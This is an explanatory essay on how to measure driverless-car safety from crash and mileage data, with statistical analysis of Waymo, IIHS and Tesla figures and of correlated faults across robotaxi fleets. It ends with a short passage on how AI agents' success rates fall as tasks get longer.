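Analysts can measure a driverless car's risk by counting its crashes and dividing by the miles it has driven, instead of calculating it from the error rates of the car's parts. The count already includes any crashes in which two sensors failed together, so nobody has to estimate how often that happens. The crash rate also gives the product of p and h directly, even if both are unknown. But serious crashes are rare, so the cars have to drive a very long way before analysts can measure how often they happen.

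### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three, with miles in place of trials, gives the distance n that a car must drive without a death to support that rate with 95% confidence. In its exact form:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles**

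A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 274 million miles. A fleet twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

It takes longer to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing an injury rate takes far fewer miles, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before they sell the cars.

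The website Driverless Future objects that this puts too much weight on deaths. A car that rarely has minor crashes probably rarely has fatal ones too, so a few million miles of data on the more frequent crashes can reveal much of what people want to know. It also argues that miles are a poor unit, since interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of fatal crashes, so a company could accumulate easy miles there. Finally, the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but after one crash a developer can fix the fault in every car or ground the whole fleet.

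These objections are reasonable, but they don't remove the problem. We can only assume that minor and fatal crashes are linked for a new kind of driver. A car could be excellent at avoiding scrapes in traffic and still fail to detect a pedestrian at full speed. Fixes also make the miles driven before them less relevant.

### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the miles with evidence from before the road test, such as simulations and checks of a car's backup systems. Strigini, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the papers on the limits of testing aircraft software.

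The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference usually starts with a probability for each possible death rate and updates those probabilities as the car drives more miles. Few engineers could justify a complete set of starting probabilities. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. It then uses the distribution that gives the least favorable answer among those that fit that belief.

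If nobody dies in the test, the least favorable distribution puts the 90% at exactly a hundredth of the human death rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Every mile without a death improves the odds, because the more dangerous car would be more likely to have killed someone by then. After n miles they are:

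**9 × e^((p − ε) × n)**

Here p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But if the engineers begin with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million miles to reach 19 to 1.

The method works best with strong evidence from before the test. To provide it, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the neural networks, that engineers can verify by conventional means. That could justify a lot of confidence in the car's ability to stop, but probably less in its ability to recognize when it should.

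A single death changes the result. A car with one death needs about 435 million miles to support a claim that it matches the human rate under the ordinary binomial bound, but about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula with 90% prior confidence. The least favorable distribution now includes a nearly perfect car. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the possibility that the car is that safe.

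A developer could also make a smaller claim that covers only the fleet's next period of driving. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before its risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. Each accident-free period justifies a longer next one. A growing fleet uses up its permitted miles faster, so the company can control its risk by adding cars slowly.

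### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock said were needed. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The last column of the table is calculated from the published differences.

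| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The figures count crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car. Waymo calculates exact Poisson intervals for its rates. For 183 injury crashes, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, so chance can't explain the difference from the human benchmark of 3.77. An error in the comparison is more likely to come from the benchmark itself.

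The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, but human drivers often don't report their crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those outcomes than they are.

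The comparison also depends on whether the analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers hit each other after driving 100 miles each, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car usually crashes with somebody else's vehicle, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

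The human benchmark comes from police records for the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The resulting human crash rates differ greatly between cities.

| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo injury crashes, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
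| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human crash rates vary across cities by a factor of more than three, while Waymo's vary by less than two. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. If the true human rate there were half the benchmark, Waymo's overall reduction would fall to about 75%, which is still large.

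The comparison still doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data don't allow it, and crashes are more frequent late at night. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Newer cars seem to explain little of the gap, since an insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. Waymo's cars drive empty between passengers, so they have fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes was lower by the same 82%.

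Koopman and Widen warn that a lower average can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. The reduction in Waymo's data varies by type of crash. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where it predicts 404. The reduction was only about half for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of the predicted 169. None of the listed types was more common than the benchmark predicts.

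Smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, could still be worse off. Suppose one of the 93 predicted pedestrian crashes would have involved a wheelchair user, but three of Waymo's seven did. Wheelchair users would then face three times their former risk, even though the total would still be 93% lower. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that companies need to address such concentrations of risk as well as the average.

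### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions that companies sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They treated a deployed airbag as enough reason to report, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

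IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on were judged likely to be reportable. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these likely reportable crashes, 64 of them without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

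With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles. This interval accounts for chance but not for errors of judgment by the researchers. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, they would have had to miss about 139 reportable crashes, more than twice as many as they found.

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The study supports Waymo's analysis, but it isn't fully independent, because its 50 million miles are part of Waymo's total and Waymo supplied the mileage figures.

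The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules for reporting crashes to the police may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. The studies also cover different years and kinds of crash, so both results could be right. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

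IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Cruise, another robotaxi operator, had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither published its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that nobody can keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow.

### What is known about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. It groups them with serious injuries and says its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The city rates imply one crash in this combined category in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo leaves a crash out of the category until it has the police report, so these numbers could rise.

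With three crashes, the 95% interval for the crash rate is about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Even the upper end is about 15% of the human rate, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer crashes per mile that kill or badly hurt someone than human drivers are.

Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show that they match human drivers. The bound would be 1.75 with one death and 2.9 with three. The national rate also includes freeways, so a local rate would be a fairer comparison.

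Waymo points out that its software doesn't speed, drink or look at a phone, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, and the software may cause other fatal crashes that a human would easily avoid.

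### From miles to decisions

A crash rate per mile can be converted into an impressively small number. Suppose a car averages 20 miles an hour and its software makes ten decisions a second. It then makes 36,000 decisions an hour, or 1,800 a mile. At the rate IIHS found:

**1.28 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,800 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per decision**

Human drivers' 4.06 crashes per million miles come to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per decision at the same pace, and that average includes people who were drunk or asleep. A low crash rate per decision therefore doesn't show that the software decides correctly all but seven times in ten billion.

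The crash rate per decision is so small partly because most decisions hardly matter. On an empty street, the car could repeat its previous decision for several seconds without harm. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 miles and lasts two seconds. If all the crashes happen in these situations, the car crashes in about one of every 780 of them. The crash rate per decision in these situations is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 90,000 times the average over all decisions.

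Most wrong decisions do no harm, because the car makes a new decision a tenth of a second later or somebody else gets out of the way. If one error in 140,000 caused a crash, the software could be wrong once in 10,000 decisions, or about every six miles, and still have only 1.28 crashes per million miles. The crash record measures only the product of p, the probability that a decision is wrong, and h, the probability that a wrong decision causes a crash.

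Wrong decisions, like missed video frames, can occur several in a row. The choice of ten decisions a second is also arbitrary. Counting 100 a second instead would cut the same car's crashes per decision to a tenth without making it any safer. Some crashes also involve no software error, such as when another driver runs into a stopped Waymo.

Measuring reliability per decision would require a log in which every decision has been judged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this for a monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. When the monitor brakes, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are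 needless interventions and two are missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis have a much shorter record. In July 2026 the company claimed they had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" meant the same as "reportable" in the IIHS study, average human drivers would have a 21% chance of driving that far without an incident. By the rule of three, Tesla's true incident rate could be as high as 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate.

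*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that Tesla's Cybercabs, which are designed for driverless service, had been in eight crashes two months after their launch. That would be 8 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven one million miles, but 0.8 if they had driven ten million. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the regulator puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars, but fleet size can't replace mileage, because a car can drive all day or sit in a parking lot.

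Even with the mileage, comparing the eight crashes with Waymo's 1.28 per million miles requires checking their severity first. IIHS excluded more than three-quarters of the crashes it examined because they were too minor to report. Human error may also cause some robotaxi crashes. One of four Tesla crash reports described by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* concerns a collision that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car.

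### Supervised driving

Far more Teslas use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Their crash rate measures the software and the driver together.

Suppose a car's software alone would crash 100 times per million miles, and an attentive driver prevents 99% of those crashes. The car then crashes once per million miles, a lower rate than Waymo's in the IIHS study. If the software improves tenfold but the driver grows bored and prevents only 90% of crashes, the rate is still one per million miles, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

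IIHS notes that supervising an automated car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much, both of which can reduce their attention. Zhao and colleagues cite the same problem as a reason not to judge safety by how often test drivers take over. Drivers can become slower to notice hazards as the software improves. A company that wants a good score can also discourage them from intervening.

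*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses the federal reports to argue that Tesla's record is getting worse. From January to September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes in which an airbag deployed, 414 of them off the highway. That is about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The rate per mile rose only if the number of miles driven grew by less than that, which Motorhead says it did.

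The mix of roads also changed, with city streets and other non-highway roads making up 36% of the supervised miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. If those roads are more dangerous, the overall crash rate would rise even with identical software and drivers. A fair comparison would need separate rates for highways and other roads, with crashes and miles that cover the same Tesla systems. Testing Tesla's claim that cars using the software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers would require the same data. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't predict how those cars would do with nobody at the wheel.

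Federal reports also identify deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which companies had reported that one of Tesla's systems was switched on. But the public versions of the reports are redacted, and a count of deaths can't show whether the systems raise or lower the risk without the number of miles driven with them on.

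### New software and new cities

A crash record describes the software that was driving at the time. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that miles driven before a software update may no longer indicate safety after it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and says testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested.

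Most updates change only part of the software, so the earlier miles are still useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence the old miles provide, starting with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the strong prior belief. How much further the new version must drive without a death depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one.

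| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt therefore requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the method no longer assumes that it probably met the original safety goal. The table also applies to moving the same car to another city, where the doubt is about the roads instead of the software.

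Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that researchers routinely combine data from different manufacturers when they study a safety technology. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo has prevented so far. Waymo relies on separate tests before deployment to decide whether a new release is safe.

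A bad release would show up slowly in the combined record. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. The fleet would have about 13 injury crashes in the next ten million miles instead of seven, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. The headline reduction would still round to 81% or 82%. To notice the change, someone would have to look at the new release separately.

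The same difficulty arises when Waymo expands to new places. Its comparison covers surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. A low crash rate in Phoenix is some evidence of how safe the cars would be in Dallas, but very little evidence of how safe they would be on an icy freeway in Minnesota.

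## Faults shared by a whole robotaxi fleet

Waymo's cars run closely related software, so when one makes a mistake at a school bus or a row of traffic cones, thousands of others may make it too. Human drivers also share bad habits, but they seldom all develop one at the same time. Since September 2025, shared problems have led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, stall during a power cut in San Francisco, and enter closed freeway lanes, but hardly any of this shows up in the company's crash rate.

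### How correlation changes the bad days

Suppose a fleet has n cars, each with probability p of failing on a given day. The average number of failing cars is np, whether or not they tend to fail together. The spread around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two cars' failures. Each car contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cars contributes ρp(1 − p), which gives:

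**variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a 0.1% daily chance of failing, an average of three cars fail per day.

| Correlation, ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 |

A correlation of 0.001 is far too small to notice by comparing pairs of cars, yet it doubles the standard deviation.

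Because the number of failures can't be negative, a standard deviation of 30 around an average of three means that most days have few failures and a few days have many. In the simplest case, no cars fail on 99 days out of 100, and about 300 fail together on the hundredth. If a single shared cause produces all the failures, ρ is roughly the share of the fleet that it stops, which is a tenth here. The same average and standard deviation could also come from one or two cars failing on an ordinary day and 600 failing together about once every 13 months.

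Adding cars doesn't reduce this variation relative to the number of failures. If failures are independent, a fleet ten times as large has ten times as many failures but only about three times the standard deviation. With ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, from 30 to 300.

### School buses in Austin

In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this to a software release dated August 20. The software already had a feature that moves the car if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so it sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus and moved it.

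Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in stages from November 5 to 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The fault affected 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) noted that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Austin officials cited by The Washington Times (2025) said at least three incidents happened after the fix was complete. Education Week (2026) reports that the district repeated its request in January and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta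 violations happened before the August release, that release can't be the only cause.

An incident on January 12, 2026, certainly had another cause. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

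In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer vacation and a citation requires a witness or a camera.

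### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The checks had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited at intersections for replies.

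Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, but some news reports wrongly described this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Even if all 63 had failed at a dark signal, more than 99% of crossings would have succeeded. But stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for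 Another Emergency?* (2026).

Accounts differ on how quickly Waymo noticed the problem. The company says requests for help rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and it suspended service 55 minutes later. But the first complaint to the city about a stalled Waymo came at about 2:30 p.m., according to a news report reposted by Lightsource. The city's emergency chief said the trouble began "almost immediately" (The Voice of San Francisco). By that timeline, Waymo took more than three hours to suspend service. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert, told Newsday that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have stopped as soon as its cars had trouble.

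Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests for help with dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help less often. Both changes address the cause directly, but Waymo won't know whether they are enough until there is another large power cut.

### Closed freeway lanes

Two attempts to fix the freeway problem have not solved it. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the later recall described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

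| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Freeway limits until cars had better information about closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway limits, new software and a recall of 3,871 cars |
| October 1 to November 9 | 11 | California ban, nationwide freeway pause and a recall of 4,488 cars |

The cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's June update addressed both errors and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The company resumed freeway service on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the update by June 29.

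On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the fall incidents. At the end of November, it still had no software fix, so the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

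Waymo's response times varied a lot. In May, it restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents. In April, it began its review nine days after the first incident and one day after the next five. In the fall, it kept the service running through 11 incidents in less than six weeks, until California intervened.

These incidents also came in clusters. If the fall total includes the three cars on US 101, 18 of the 24 incidents happened on four days. Several cars with the same software probably reached the same closure and made the same mistake. Treating the 24 incidents as independent would therefore overstate how much can be learned from them about the fleet.

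### When failing together is worse

Some faults do about as much harm whether they happen together or on different days. Ten cars that each pass a stopped school bus on one morning put about as many children at risk as ten cars that do so on ten different mornings. In a power cut, however, cars do more harm when they stall together, because they need help from the same remote staff and block the same streets.

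KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose that all 70 are helping cars in a blackout, that each request takes a minute, and that each car drives for three minutes before it reaches another dark signal and asks for confirmation. The operators can just keep up with 280 cars, each of which stands still for one minute in every four. With 800 cars, they can still answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 11.4 minutes and stands still for 8.4 of them. Nearly tripling the number of cars therefore raises the number standing still at any moment from 70 to about 590.

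The real cars asked for help at only some signals, so this calculation doesn't give their actual waits. The example still shows why a system that copes with a small outage can suddenly fail in a larger one. It also shows why suspending service early matters, since removing 520 of the 800 cars would clear the queue.

Blocked streets are a similar problem. An ambulance can usually drive around one stalled car. Say it has three routes, and each is blocked 0.1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three are blocked on one trip in a billion. If the blockages all happen on one day in 100, when each route has a 10% chance of being blocked, all three are blocked on one trip in 100,000. That is 10,000 times as often, even though the average number of blocked streets is the same.

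Stalled robotaxis can also block each other, as some did in the San Francisco blackout, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately. An earthquake or a large fire could be much worse than a power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled cars could then block the roads.

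### Why crash rates miss this harm

A stopped car that blocks an ambulance adds neither a crash nor any miles to the crash statistics, even if the patient dies because of the delay. At the time of the San Francisco hearing on the blackout, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in the city than human drivers. That figure may be correct, but it doesn't account for the 40-minute delay.

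The school-bus and freeway faults are different because they could easily cause crashes. None of the reported incidents led to one, perhaps because the cars could still detect and avoid people, or because nobody happened to be in the way. A dangerous car could get through a few dozen such incidents without a crash by luck, so regulators are right to count the violations themselves.

Even a shared fault that caused crashes might barely change the average crash rate. A bad software release, for example, would barely change it at first. The Poisson interval around Waymo's crash rate assumes that crashes are independent, so it doesn't account for a day when many cars crash at once.

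### One repair for every car

The same uniformity lets Waymo install a correction in every car within days, a large advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn from their own mistakes or tickets. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. Teaching those five drivers to stop would not change how the city's other drivers behave. Waymo says its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*).

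A company can also finish a repair before it files the recall. One of the two November 2026 recalls concerned Waymo cars that responded badly to police officers directing traffic. Waymo finished the update for this fault on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

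But the school-bus and freeway problems both came back after Waymo had updated every affected car. The same dangerous behavior can have several causes, and a software fix that removes only one leaves every car exposed to the rest. The November 2025 update may well have corrected the calculation about blocking the bus, but it couldn't prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer.

A fix can be useful even if incidents continue after it. If Waymo's cars entered one closure for every 100 they passed before June, and one for every 1,000 afterward, the update cut the rate of these errors by about 90%. Nobody outside Waymo can check this unless the company publishes how many closures and stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they handled wrongly. The advantage over human drivers applies only to faults that a company finds, understands and removes. Updates can also spread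 new faults quickly, as the August 2025 release did, which partly offsets that advantage.

### Releasing new software in stages

A company can limit that damage by installing a new version in a few cars first and adding more only if nothing goes wrong. If 300 of 3,000 cars have the new version, a fault in it can affect at most a tenth of the fleet. The company can also compare those cars with the other 2,700. If both groups drive in the same conditions and the two versions are equally safe, there is only a one-in-1,000 probability that the first three incidents will all involve cars with the new version.

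Small stages reveal common faults but not rare ones. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations across 3,067 cars in eight weeks, or about one per 14,000 car-days. For each stage, the table shows the chance that a fault appears at least once, assuming that incidents are independent and the stage lasts ten days.

| Cars with the new version | Fault appears once per 1,000 car-days | Fault appears once per 14,000 car-days |
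|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 2% |
| 300 | 95% | 19% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

A fault as rare as the school-bus one would go undetected in the first two stages about four times out of five. Waymo found the first known case only after deploying the August release broadly. Longer stages would help, but testing in conditions likely to reveal faults would be better. If each of 30 test cars met 50 times as many stopped school buses as an average car, the chance of seeing the fault in ten days would rise from 2% to 66%. Engineers could do this safely with a borrowed bus on a closed course.

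Releasing the software in stages would not have prevented the San Francisco stalls, because the confirmation checks were already in use and the trigger came from outside the software. Preventing that kind of problem requires a limit on how many cars may operate in one area, based on how many the remote staff can help at once.

### When to stop the whole fleet

A company also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to suspend service. In the fleet that averages three failures a day, ten or more independent failures would happen on about one day in 900, so a rule to suspend service at the tenth failure would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If a shared fault was about to stop 300 cars, this rule would suspend service after 3% of them had failed. Rare and dangerous errors, such as driving into a construction zone, justify a much lower threshold, perhaps a single case.

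The rule for stopping the fleet should usually apply only in the conditions where the fault matters. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways without ending service on city streets, and Austin's school district asked it to stay off the roads only when children were traveling. The cars also need a safer way to stop than halting in the lane. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depot in waves.

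Restrictions can reach a fleet much faster than repairs. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road that it couldn't safely cross, and the company changed its operations the same day (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The recall covered 3,791 cars (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)). The staged school-bus repair took 12 days, and the last of the 12 citations came on November 14, before the repair was finished. Restricting the cars first would have given Waymo time to install the repair cautiously without leaving the old fault on the road.

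## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

A longer job gives a software agent more chances to make a mistake, and the agent often can't recover from one. If it misreads a file early on, every later step may build on that error. A driverless car, by contrast, can recover from most wrong decisions because it decides again a tenth of a second later.

### A constant chance of failure

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and a single failed step ruins the task. The probability of success is then:

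**success = (1 − ε)^n**

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Doubling the number of steps squares the probability of success.

The model is awkward to apply because a step has no natural size. An agent can edit ten files with ten commands or with one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by how long a person would need for them. He proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those human minutes, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Each agent then has a half-life, T₅₀, the length of task that it completes half the time:

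**success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)**

Here t is the time a person would take to do the task. An agent is as likely to finish a one-hour task as six ten-minute tasks in a row. If it has a 50% chance of finishing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent completes with any chosen probability, p:

**Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)**

An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks one sixty-ninth as long. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

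Ord tested the model on results for several agents. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes and 80% of those that took 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, which is close, given how noisy the data are.

### How METR measures time horizons

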